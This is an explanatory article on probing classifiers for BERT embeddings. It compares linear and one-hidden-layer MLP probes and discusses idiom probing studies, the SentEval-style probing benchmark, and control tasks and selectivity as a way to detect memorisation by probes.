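# One-hidden-layer MLP probes and distributed information in BERT embeddings

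## What a probe is and what one hidden layer adds

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of an already trained neural network to find out whether those vectors carry information about some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the idiomatic sense of a phrase. These vectors are usually called representations or embeddings. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, traces it to studies of word vectors from 2015. Researchers developed probes because a language model's vectors are long lists of numbers with no meanings attached, and a good score on an end task reveals little about what the vectors contain.

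The simplest probes are linear. A popular alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer. Some researchers choose it because they think the information in BERT embeddings is distributed, meaning that many dimensions carry it jointly. This raises the questions of whether distributed information requires the extra layer and how much of the score is due to the probe rather than the embeddings. To answer either question, we first need to understand the probing procedure.

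### From a sentence to a vector

The first probing studies examined static word vectors, sentence embeddings and recurrent networks. Many later ones examine BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They hid 15% of the tokens and trained it to predict them from the words on both sides, and to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. They gave it no labels for parts of speech or idioms, so any information its vectors carry about such things is a by-product of this training.

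BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. It first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special marker in front. Each token starts out as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. Every layer then computes a new vector of 768 numbers for each token, using the vectors of all the tokens to its left and right. A ten-token input therefore yields 120 vectors, ten at each layer. Because each vector depends on the surrounding tokens, the vector for "road" in "hit the road" differs from the one in a sentence about asphalt.

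Probing for a property of a word requires one vector per word. When BERT splits a word into pieces, a common solution is to use the vector of the first piece. Probing for a property of a whole sentence requires one vector per sentence, usually made by averaging each of the 768 dimensions across all the token vectors. The alternative is to use the vector of the [CLS] marker at the front. Devlin and colleagues intended that vector for classification, but cautioned that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is trained further on a task.

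Probing rules out that further training. One can fine-tune BERT for a task, adjusting all 110 million parameters to the labelled data, or freeze it and use its vectors as fixed inputs to another classifier. Devlin and colleagues found that freezing reduced performance only slightly on recognising names in text. A recurrent network given the frozen vectors from the top four layers had an F1 score of 96.1, against 96.4 for fine-tuning. For them, freezing was useful because it was convenient and saved computation. A probing study has to freeze BERT, because if training on the labels could change the vectors, the experiment would test what BERT can be taught.

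### A probing experiment from start to finish

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2021) give a simple example of every step in *Finding BERT's Idiomatic Key*. They trained a probe to predict whether a sentence uses an expression such as "blow the whistle" idiomatically or literally. The labels came from an existing collection of 2,984 English sentences built around 56 verb-noun expressions. Of these sentences, 2,016 were idiomatic, 550 were literal and the rest were unclear. To keep the probe from scoring well just by favouring the more common label, they used all 550 literal sentences and 550 randomly chosen idiomatic ones, and repeated the random draw 20 times.

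They then ran each sentence through an unmodified BERT-base and averaged the final layer into one 768-number vector. They trained a probe with one hidden layer on 80% of the sentences, 880 in each draw, to output a number near 1 for idiomatic use and near 0 for literal use. Training changed only the probe's weights. On the 220 sentences they had held back, the probe's average output was 0.85 for idiomatic sentences and 0.17 for literal ones.

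Probes are tested on held-out data because a classifier can do well on its training examples without having learned anything general. A random split leaves sentences with the same expression in both the training and test sets, so a probe may score better by learning that a given expression is usually idiomatic. In *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) prevented this by using a subset of the same collection, training on 21 expressions and testing on seven others whose verbs never occurred in the training set.

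The most common score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy can mislead when one class is more common than the other. The subset that Klubička and colleagues used has 749 idiomatic and 456 literal sentences, so a probe that labelled every sentence idiomatic would be right on 62% of the whole set without using the vectors. They reported AUC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. According to Google's teaching page *Classification*, this area is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

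On the unfamiliar expressions, Klubička and colleagues obtained an average AUC of 0.84 over 50 runs from BERT's vectors. The same probe trained on random vectors got 0.50. Vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single vector whatever the context, got 0.75. Averaging word vectors that ignore context is therefore enough to achieve well over half of BERT's improvement over chance. A probing score means little without the score from a simpler input for comparison.

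Researchers still use this procedure, even after moving on from the models they first used it on. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, applied it layer by layer to seven models and six languages, using a hidden layer of 50 units.

### The two probes

Call the frozen vector h. A linear probe computes

softmax(Ah + b).

The matrix A has one row of 768 weights for each label. Multiplying h by a row gives a weighted sum of the vector's dimensions, and b adds a constant, so each label gets one score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two labels, a single score is enough, because only the difference between the two scores matters. The logistic function converts that single score to a number between 0 and 1.

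The one-hidden-layer probe is

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)),

where g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Both formulas follow Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who drop the constants from the second one for brevity. With the constants in place, as Aduah and Meyer write it, the probe is softmax(W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂).

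Each row of W₁, with its constant, is one hidden unit. The unit computes a weighted sum of all 768 dimensions of h, adds the constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Geometrically, each unit divides the space of vectors with a flat boundary. Its output is zero on one side and rises linearly with distance from the boundary on the other. The second matrix then takes weighted sums of the units' outputs, as a linear probe does with the dimensions of h. The whole probe can therefore be seen as a linear probe on a new set of features, which are learned during training to help predict the property.

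The hidden layer makes a difference only because of the nonlinearity g. Without g, W₂(W₁h) equals (W₂W₁)h, and since W₂W₁ is just another matrix, the probe is linear again. A linear probe already uses all 768 dimensions at once. With the hidden layer, the effect of one dimension on the score can also depend on the values of the others, so the probe can compute functions that no single weighted sum can.

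The names for this probe are inconsistent. Hewitt and Liang call it MLP-1 because it has one hidden layer, and use MLP-2 for a probe with two. Others count the weight matrices and call it a "two-layer MLP", so that term usually means an MLP-1, not an MLP-2. Older mathematical papers sometimes use "three-layer", which includes the input. The only reliable way to identify the probe is by its formula or its number of hidden layers.

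For a two-way task on BERT-base, a linear probe with one output has 768 weights and one constant, or 769 parameters in all. A probe with 100 hidden units has 76,800 weights into the hidden layer, 100 constants there, 100 weights to the output and one more constant. That makes 77,001 parameters, about 100 times as many. In the idiom experiment with 880 training sentences, this is about 87 parameters per sentence, whereas a linear probe would have fewer than one.

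The figure of 100 hidden units is the default in *MLPClassifier*, the class from the Python library scikit-learn that both idiom studies used to build their probes. It doesn't reflect anything about BERT or idioms. Hewitt and Liang started from 1,000 hidden units for tagging words with 45 parts of speech. On BERT-base vectors, a probe of that size would have 814,045 parameters, compared with 34,605 for a linear probe. A probe's capacity is the range of mappings from vectors to labels that it can fit, and researchers have often set it by habit.

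### What the universal approximation theorem promises

Is one hidden layer enough, or might a property need two or five? In principle one is enough. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved this for hidden units whose output climbs from 0 to 1. ReLU has no upper limit, so their main result does not cover it directly. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, closed the gap. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of the input space, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Then there is some number k of hidden units, with weights w and β and constants θ, such that the sum

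β₁g(w₁·h − θ₁) + … + βₖg(wₖ·h − θₖ)

stays within ε of f(h) everywhere in the region. For all the functions g in common use, this holds exactly when g is not a polynomial. The reason for the exception is short. If g is a polynomial of degree d, every such sum is a polynomial of degree d at most, however many units one adds. ReLU is not a polynomial, so it qualifies.

A rule that jumps from "literal" to "idiomatic" is not continuous, but Hornik and colleagues also covered functions with jumps, provided that errors are allowed on a small share of inputs. Leshno and colleagues stress that the theorem fails in general without the constants. For example, in a ReLU probe with no constants, doubling h doubles every score, so the predicted label cannot depend on the vector's length, or norm.

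The theorem is a weaker justification for using a one-hidden-layer probe than it seems, because it allows the hidden layer to be arbitrarily wide. Hornik and colleagues left open how many units a given accuracy requires and how that number grows with the input dimension. A probe with 100 hidden units depends on the 768-dimensional vector h only through 100 weighted sums, so it gives the same output for any two vectors that have the same sums, however else they differ.

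The theorem also says only that good weights exist, not that training will find them. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper does not concern learning. A probe's training algorithm starts from random weights and has only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled points, and infinitely many functions agree on those points but differ everywhere else. More width makes this worse, because, as Hornik and colleagues showed, n hidden units of a suitable kind can reproduce any values on n distinct points, including random values.

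They wrote that when a network fails, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. Only the last concerns the vectors themselves. A poor score from a 100-unit probe is therefore weak evidence that BERT's vectors lack a property, since too few hidden units or too little data would produce the same result.

### Three meanings of "encodes"

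Papers usually describe a successful probe as showing that the representation "encodes" the property. Belinkov found that the literature also uses related terms, such as quality, readability, extractability and usability, often without defining them. These terms cover at least three different claims.

One claim is that the property is recoverable, meaning that some method, however elaborate, could predict it from the vector better than chance. Information theory measures this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. This is a rather weak claim about a language model, because the property can also be recoverable from the raw text of a sentence. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

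A stronger claim is that the property is easy to recover, meaning that a low-capacity probe or a small set of labelled examples is enough. The strictest version in common use is that the property is linearly readable, meaning that a linear probe can recover it. Both claims imply that the model represents the information in a more convenient form than raw text does. But "easy" has no natural threshold, and much of the disagreement over probes is about where to set one.

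The remaining claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that BERT's predictions would change if the information were removed from its vectors. This is independent of how easily a probe can extract the property. A model's vectors might encode information that is easy to extract but has no effect on its output.

In the idiom experiments, the probe used by Klubička and colleagues scored an AUC of 0.84 on unfamiliar expressions, against 0.50 for random vectors. This is good evidence that idiomatic use is recoverable from BERT's final layer. It doesn't show how easily, because the probe had 77,001 parameters and the score alone can't establish whether a linear probe with 769 would have been enough. It also doesn't show whether BERT uses the information, because the probe only read BERT's vectors and nothing was passed back to BERT. In the earlier study, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher masked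 words in the input and watched the probe's output shift. They described the result as locating the signal "BERT uses" to tell literal from idiomatic expressions, but they had located the signal their probe used.

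## The case for a one-hidden-layer probe

The earliest probing studies used linear classifiers. Probes with hidden layers became common within about three years, partly because researchers built training sets large enough to fit them, and partly because they worried that linear probes might miss information.

### The first probes were linear

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, compared six kinds of static word vectors across seven languages. A probe had to predict a word's grammatical properties, such as part of speech, gender, case or tense, from that word's vector alone. Köhn chose a linear classifier because the vectors had many dimensions, up to 200, and because a linear classifier shows how the vector space is organised, which Köhn considered more important.

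The insight comes from a short proof. A linear classifier gives each class c a score f_c and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it puts two vectors x and y in class c. Any point between them has the form z = (1 − λ)x + λy, with λ between 0 and 1, and because the scores are linear,

f_c(z) = (1 − λ)f_c(x) + λf_c(y).

If a linear probe scores class c above every other class at two points, it also does so at every point between them, so each class occupies a single convex region. With one popular kind of vector, Köhn's linear probe predicted parts of speech with 94.4% accuracy, which means that nearly all nouns lie in one such region and nearly all verbs in another. The same score from an MLP would not support that conclusion, because an MLP can assign many scattered regions to one class.

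In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) probed the encoders of translation systems, which turn a source sentence into a vector. They used logistic regression, which is the linear probe defined earlier. They said they did this because nobody could inspect 1,000 units one by one, which explains why they used a probe but not why they chose a linear one. On vectors from an English-to-French system, the probe distinguished active from passive sentences with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for always answering "active". On vectors from a network that had only learned to copy English sentences, its accuracy was 82.7%.

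Linearity turned out to be useful because each unit had its own weight in the probe. Shi and colleagues repeatedly removed the units with the smallest weights until ten were left. Those ten did almost as well as all 1,000 for voice and tense, but much worse for parts of speech in the translation encoders, and they concluded that part-of-speech information was "more distributed". They found this with a linear probe, eight years before the paper that gives distributed information as a reason for using an MLP.

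The same study contains an early warning about high-capacity probes. Shi and colleagues also trained a decoder, a large nonlinear network, to write out a sentence's full parse tree from the frozen vector. They cautioned that the nonlinearity alone would raise the scores, so they compared the translation encoders with baseline models as well as looking at their absolute scores. Among the trees that standard software could score, those from the two translation encoders reached F1 scores of about 80, against 59 for the copying network and 90 for a network trained to parse. Shi and colleagues also pointed out that one could turn the copying network's vector back into the original sentence and run an ordinary parser on it, which would produce good trees even from vectors with no particular syntactic organisation.

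Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, also used logistic regression and gave no reason for choosing it. They trained the probe on 1,000 sentences and tested it on 500. One task was to tell whether "school" was the agent of the verb (doing the action) or the patient (having it done to it). The probe scored 91% on vectors from Skip-Thought, a recurrent network, and about 48% on averaged word vectors, no better than guessing.

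That failure is easy to interpret because averaging discards word order. "The school hired the professor" and "the professor hired the school" get identical vectors, so no probe could separate them. Researchers seldom know this much about how a vector was made. When a linear probe fails on BERT, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) stated the assumption behind such negative results in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. If they could not train a classifier to predict a property from a vector, they would conclude that the vector did not encode the property, or not in a useful way. This conclusion depends on the choice of classifiers, since the failure of linear ones shows only that the property is not linearly readable.

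Adi and colleagues found that averaged word vectors unexpectedly encode sentence length. The averages predicted which of eight length bands a sentence belonged to with 45% to 65% accuracy, against 20% for always choosing the most common band. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so particular words could not be the main clue. The norm of the average falls as the sentence grows, because word vectors are centred roughly on zero and averaging more of them brings the result closer to zero. The norm is computed from all the dimensions, so the information about length is spread across them.

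### The benchmark that spread the MLP

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, turned probing into a benchmark that others could download. They used an MLP in case sentence vectors encode some properties nonlinearly, and their design criteria therefore called for enough data to train classifiers with many parameters. They noted that much smaller training sets had limited Shi and colleagues to logistic regression.

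Each of the ten tasks has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The sentences come from a collection of books and are 5 to 28 words long. Every class has the same number of examples, and Conneau and colleagues tried to prevent probes from using shortcuts. In the tense task, for instance, no verb form that determines the answer appears in both the training and test sets, so the probe can't succeed by memorising verbs.

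Conneau and colleagues applied the tasks to three encoder architectures. Two were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, which read the sentence in both directions. One of these used the network's last state as the sentence vector, and the other ("max pooling") took the highest value that each dimension reached anywhere in the sentence. The third was a convolutional network. They trained each architecture in seven ways: translating English into French, German or Finnish, reproducing the input sentence, writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence, and judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. They also kept an untrained version of each with random weights, which made 24 encoders. BERT was not among them because it appeared later that year.

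The probe was an MLP with sigmoid units, which convert any number to a value between 0 and 1. For each task, Conneau and colleagues used the validation set to choose among 50, 100 and 200 hidden units. They also used it to set the strength of two safeguards against overfitting: a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off a random share of units during training.

The trained encoders generally beat averaged word vectors, but training contributed little to some high scores. In SOMO ("semantic odd man out"), the probe detects whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original. It scored 73.3% on an untrained max-pooling LSTM and 73.2% on the same encoder after training on French translation. A probing score well above chance is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the property in training.

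In their supplementary materials, Conneau and colleagues reran the tasks with logistic regression. The table compares the two probes on the max-pooling LSTM trained on French translation, which they singled out as a good encoder. Scores are accuracies in per cent, and the gain is the difference in percentage points.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Logistic regression | MLP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
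| SentLen | Sentence length, in six bands | 79.3 | 80.1 | 0.8 |
| WC | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 58.3 | – | – |
| TreeDepth | Depth of the parse tree | 45.7 | 51.7 | 6.0 |
| TopConst | Sequence of top-level phrases | 80.5 | 81.9 | 1.4 |
| BShift | Whether two adjacent words have changed places | 71.2 | 73.7 | 2.5 |
| Tense | Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 89.5 | 1.7 |
| SubjNum | Singular or plural subject | 88.1 | 90.3 | 2.2 |
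| ObjNum | Singular or plural object | 86.3 | 89.1 | 2.8 |
| SOMO | Whether a random word replaces a noun or verb | 69.9 | 73.2 | 3.3 |
| CoordInv | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 71.8 | 75.4 | 3.6 |

Conneau and colleagues reported only logistic regression scores for the word content task (WC) because logistic regression consistently did better than the MLP there. The hidden layer's width may explain this, since the MLP had to compute scores for 1,000 labels from at most 200 hidden units.

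The MLP gained an average of 2.7 points on the other nine tasks. Conneau and colleagues inferred that a linear readout can extract most linguistic properties. They noted that the gain exceeded three points only on TreeDepth, SOMO and CoordInv, which arguably require the most nuanced linguistic knowledge.

This pattern doesn't hold for all their encoders. With the convolutional network trained on the same French translation task, the gain exceeded three points on six tasks and reached 7.7 on TreeDepth and 7.3 on SOMO. The largest gain overall was 13.2 points, on TreeDepth, for the last-state LSTM trained to write out parse trees. The next largest was 11.8 points, on sentence length, where averaged word vectors scored 54.8% with logistic regression and 66.6% with the MLP.

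Nuance can't be the whole explanation, because sentence length is hardly a nuanced linguistic property. For sentence length, a more likely cause is the shrinking norm that Adi and colleagues found, since no weighted sum of a vector's dimensions equals its norm. The hidden layer could also lower scores. On the untrained last-state LSTM, logistic regression scored 52.2% on swapped words and the MLP scored 49.8%.

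Conneau and colleagues released their datasets and tools hoping they would become a standard. Later researchers adopted the probe along with the tasks.

### The argument from distributed information

One of the later studies to use these tasks is also the one that argues from distributed information. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, used nine of the ten tasks and justified their probe in a short passage, which amounts to the following argument:

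1. MLPs with one hidden layer are among the standard probes. Here they cite Conneau and colleagues.
2. Dense embeddings such as BERT's can hold information in a distributed manner, for example in the norm. Here they cite Klubička and Kelleher's *Probing with Noise* (2022).
3. An MLP can integrate information from across an embedding.
4. An MLP probe can therefore use distributed information.

They conclude that a probe with one hidden layer of ReLU units is a suitable choice.

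Using a standard probe makes new scores easier to compare with old ones, but it doesn't show that the probe suits the vectors. An MLP integrates information from across the embedding, but so does a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all 768 dimensions. Integration is therefore a reason to choose an MLP over a probe that reads only a few dimensions, but not, by itself, over a linear probe.

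The case for a one-hidden-layer probe also needs the premise that some of the distributed information is not linearly readable. The norm of an embedding is an example, because it is the square root of the sum of the squared dimensions. But Shi and colleagues recovered parts of speech from translation encoders with a linear probe, so some distributed information is linearly readable. Whether this is true of idiomatic use is an empirical question.

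### What the probe found in the idiom study

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture, recognise idioms from the topic of a sentence or from other cues. They used the same collection of verb-noun expressions as the earlier idiom studies, but kept all 2,566 sentences with a clear label. A topic model grouped the sentences by which words tend to occur together. They trained the probe on four fifths of the sentences in one topic, then tested it on the remaining fifth and on sentences from other topics. They repeated this with ten topic models, set to find between 5 and 50 topics.

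If the probe relies on topic, its score should drop on new topics. A check of this method used almost 120,000 sentences from the swapped-words task, where topic should not matter because a sentence keeps the same vocabulary when two of its words are swapped.

On the idiom task, the probe's AUC with BERT's best layer was 0.86 on familiar topics and 0.77 on new ones. The AUCs were 0.89 and 0.79 with RoBERTa, and 0.77 and 0.66 with averaged GloVe vectors. On the swapped-word task, the probe scored 0.94 on both familiar and new topics with BERT's best layer, but performed at chance with GloVe. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher concluded that BERT and RoBERTa encode both topic and other information, but distinguish idiomatic usage primarily through topic.

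The drop of about 0.09 for BERT is good evidence that topic matters. The word "primarily" is harder to justify, because a score of 0.77 on new topics is still far above chance. Part of the drop may also come from new expressions, as Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher acknowledge, because sentences with the same expression tended to fall into the same topic, so a new topic often meant new expressions.

The study reveals less about the probe. Hewitt and Liang had warned that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself, so Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher trained the same probe on random vectors to measure this, and it scored about 0.50. But they drew a new random vector for every sentence, so nothing in the training vectors could help with the test vectors, and a probe of any size would have scored about 0.50. BERT's vectors are probably similar for sentences with the same expression, which would help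 a probe learn which expressions are usually idiomatic. The random vectors can't show how much of the probe's score on BERT's vectors comes from this. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also didn't train a linear probe on the same vectors, so the study can't show whether the hidden layer helped.

The small amount of training data is another concern. With five topics, each has about 513 idiom sentences, about 410 of them for training. With scikit-learn's default of 100 hidden units, as in the earlier idiom studies, the probe had nearly 190 parameters for every training sentence. Conneau and colleagues built sets of 100,000 sentences to train an MLP, while the idiom study trained a similar probe on less than 1% as many.

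### Why a failed linear probe proves little

A better argument for the hidden layer concerns what a researcher can conclude when a probe fails. It doesn't depend on information being distributed.

Suppose that two dimensions of a vector, h₁ and h₂, vary symmetrically around zero, and that a sentence has some property exactly when they have the same sign. Reversing both signs leaves the property unchanged but reverses the weighted sum a₁h₁ + a₂h₂. Whatever the weights, the sum therefore ranks sentences no better than chance, and a linear probe gets an AUC of 0.5. A probe with four ReLU units can solve the task perfectly by computing

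g(h₁ + h₂) + g(−h₁ − h₂) − g(h₁ − h₂) − g(h₂ − h₁).

This equals |h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|, which is positive when the signs match and negative when they differ. A researcher who tried only the linear probe might report that the vectors lack the property, although two of their numbers determine it.

In principle, a probe with a hidden layer can also represent any linear probe, given enough hidden units. If g is the ReLU function, then g(s) − g(−s) = s for any number s, so two ReLU units can reproduce any linear score. A probe with 100 hidden units can therefore reproduce every linear probe with up to 50 labels. Training may not find those weights, and the cases where logistic regression beat the MLP show that this matters in practice, so a cautious researcher can run both probes.

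A small hidden layer adds little computation. A probe with 100 hidden units has less than 0.1% as many parameters as BERT-base, and BERT has to produce the same vectors first whether the probe is linear or has a hidden layer. The layer is worth adding if the aim is to avoid declaring a property absent when it is present.

Conneau and colleagues found that averaged word vectors scored 50.3% on the SOMO task with logistic regression, which is chance, and 54.2% with the MLP. They described the averages as performing randomly. But with 10,000 test sentences, the standard error for guessing is only half a percentage point, so 54.2% indicates a weak signal that the linear probe missed.

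The same argument could justify ever more complex probes, however, because a failed MLP can't show that information is absent any more than a failed linear probe can. Conneau and colleagues' MLP scored only 17.5% on word content for a max-pooling LSTM trained to reproduce its input, compared with 88.8% for the untrained version. Yet the trained network had learned to rebuild whole sentences from the same vectors, so they presumably carry a good deal of information about the words. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the network stores this information in a complex form that their MLP could not easily read.

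A hidden layer gives the probe more capacity, which makes it less likely to miss information in the vectors but more likely to score well because of what the probe itself learns. The added layer therefore makes a claim that a property is absent more convincing, but makes it harder to defend a claim that BERT has organised its vectors around a property.

### Reasons, habits and defaults

None of these arguments determines how large the hidden layer should be. Conneau and colleagues used validation data to choose among three sizes, while Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher accepted the software's default. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's argument about distributed information would have justified 10 units or 1,000 just as well. They also kept the same settings for every task, so with five topics the probe was trained on about 410 sentences for idioms and about 19,000 for swapped words.

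Two groups that use the same library's default settings will end up with the same probe, even if neither has thought about its size. This makes their results easier to compare, but their shared use of 100 hidden units is not evidence that 100 is a good number.

The design was still in use in 2025. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher published the final version of their study in that year's volume of the journal *Natural Language Processing*. That year, Aduah and Meyer described their 50-unit probe as a balance between complexity and simplicity. They mentioned the views that linear probes are less prone to memorisation and that some linguistic features may not be linearly separable. For the second, they cited Conneau and colleagues, whose own comparison had found logistic regression close to the MLP on most tasks.

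## The case for a simple probe: control tasks and memorisation

Many researchers prefer simple probes because a hidden layer makes a probe better at learning a property from the labels, even when the vectors contain little information about it.

### Why Alain and Bengio chose linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied networks that classify images. The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier with the same formula as a linear probe, so training pushes the earlier layers to produce features that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe on one of those layers measures how well a linear classifier can already use its features. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes misclassified 99% of validation images at the input, 77% about halfway through and 31% at the last layer tested.

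Measuring mutual information would not have shown this progress, because the information a layer carries about the class can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next, even as the probes improve. Alain and Bengio illustrated the point by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of raw computer code. The printout contains more information, but people could recognise the danger in time only from the picture.

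Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason for using linear probes. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal. Adding a hidden layer removes that guarantee, and they thought it premature to use multi-layer probes.

The argument from the last layer is weaker for BERT. BERT was trained without part-of-speech labels, so nothing in its training directly pushed part-of-speech information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe can still test whether the information ended up in that form.

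Alain and Bengio thought that even linear probes could be unsafe. Some layers of their networks had hundreds of thousands of features or more, so they gave each probe a random 1,000 of them. They warned that large networks can fit random labels, and that a probe that did the same would give meaningless measurements. Three years later, Hewitt and Liang used random labels to measure this danger.

### Building a control task

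A control task has the same vectors and the same set of labels as the real task, but it pairs them at random. Hewitt and Liang drew one random label for each word type, meaning each distinct word, and gave it to all of that word's occurrences, or tokens. For the sentence "The dog saw the cat", the result might look like this:

| Token | The | dog | saw | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
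| Control label | verb | adjective | preposition | verb | adverb |

Both tokens of "the" get the same control label. If another sentence mentions a rusty saw, "saw" is now a noun, but its control label is still preposition.

A language model can't have learned these labels in training, because they are random. Its vectors can only help the probe recognise each word, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. Accuracy on the control task therefore measures how well the probe can memorise labels for words, given those vectors. Hewitt and Liang subtracted it from accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. They drew the control labels in proportion to how often the real ones occur, so that neither task was easier to guess.

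They built a second control task for dependency edges. In the real task, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, so "dog" in the example attaches to "saw". In the control task, each word type gets one of three rules at random: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

### Why held-out data do not remove the problem

Testing on held-out data is the usual protection against memorisation, and it works when a probe memorises individual examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports 1,272 MLP probes trained on the internal vectors of language models, of which 591 ranked the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples. But 426 of those did so for less than 10% of the test examples. The paper describes this as the kind of failure that control tasks were designed to detect, though testing on held-out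 data had already revealed it.

Control tasks are needed to detect memorisation that carries over to the test set. Most words in the test sentences of a tagging experiment also occur in the training data, and a probe that has memorised the label for each word type can reuse those labels on the test set. Hewitt and Liang point out that the highest possible score on the control task is the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. One of their probes reached 94.1% on the control task, so more than nine tenths of the test tokens must have been words seen in training.

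The same kind of table does well on real parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tagged each word in a test set of *Wall Street Journal* text with its most frequent tag in the training set, which was correct for 89.9% of tokens. They then gave each word type a fixed random vector and trained a probe with 1,000 hidden units on those vectors. It scored about 90% on the held-out sentences, although the vectors contained no linguistic information.

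In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanied the control-task paper, Hewitt explained how memorisation can mislead. Suppose a language has three parts of speech, but a model's vectors distinguish only two groups of words. If the vectors also identify each word, a probe can memorise which words belong to the third part of speech and separate all three. Its score would then suggest that the model had learned to distinguish all three, when the probe had learned the third itself.

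### What Hewitt and Liang found

Hewitt and Liang ran both pairs of tasks on ELMo, a 2018 language model that processes a sentence in both directions with two layers of recurrent networks. They trained the probes on first-layer vectors from about 40,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences. For dependency edges, the simplest probe was bilinear. It multiplies each dimension of one word's vector by each dimension of the other's and scores the pair with a weighted sum of the products. The table shows accuracies in per cent and selectivity in percentage points. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

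| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear, weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
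| Dependency edges | One hidden layer, 1,000 units, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points, which alone would give a researcher no reason to prefer either probe. It raised accuracy on the control task by 21.6 points, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that the larger probe's extra capacity might explain its small gain on the real task.

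On dependency edges, the hidden layer added 3.3 points, but the probe did slightly better on the random rules than on the grammatical ones, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang contrast this with a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe, but that probe used dropout. Without dropout, its selectivity was 6.6, so the gap between the default probes is smaller than their discussion suggests.

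A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. The lookup table's 89.9% roughly estimates the score possible from word identity alone on this kind of text. The probes' 97% must therefore also depend on context, although a probe can memorise combinations of words as well as single words.

### Which restrictions worked

Reducing the number of hidden units was the most successful restriction for parts of speech. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the probe lost 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. This is probably because the smaller probe has to make every decision from ten weighted sums of the vector, which are evidently enough to separate 45 parts of speech but leave much less room for the identities of thousands of words. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the common MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units had far more capacity than they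 needed.

Even so, the 10-unit probe was less selective than an ordinary linear probe. Hewitt and Liang also restricted the linear probe to ten weighted sums, which raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Training on fewer sentences made probes more selective on part-of-speech tagging but considerably less accurate on dependency edges. Weight decay helped on both tasks at the right strength, but there was no obvious way to know that strength in advance. Stopping training early made little difference on part-of-speech tagging but helped the MLPs on dependency edges.

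Dropout, the most popular safeguard at the time, did not reliably help MLPs. For parts of speech, it raised the one-hidden-layer probe's control score from 92.8% to 93.4% and lowered its selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. This makes sense because researchers use dropout to improve performance on held-out data, and on a control task a probe improves by memorising the label assigned to each word.

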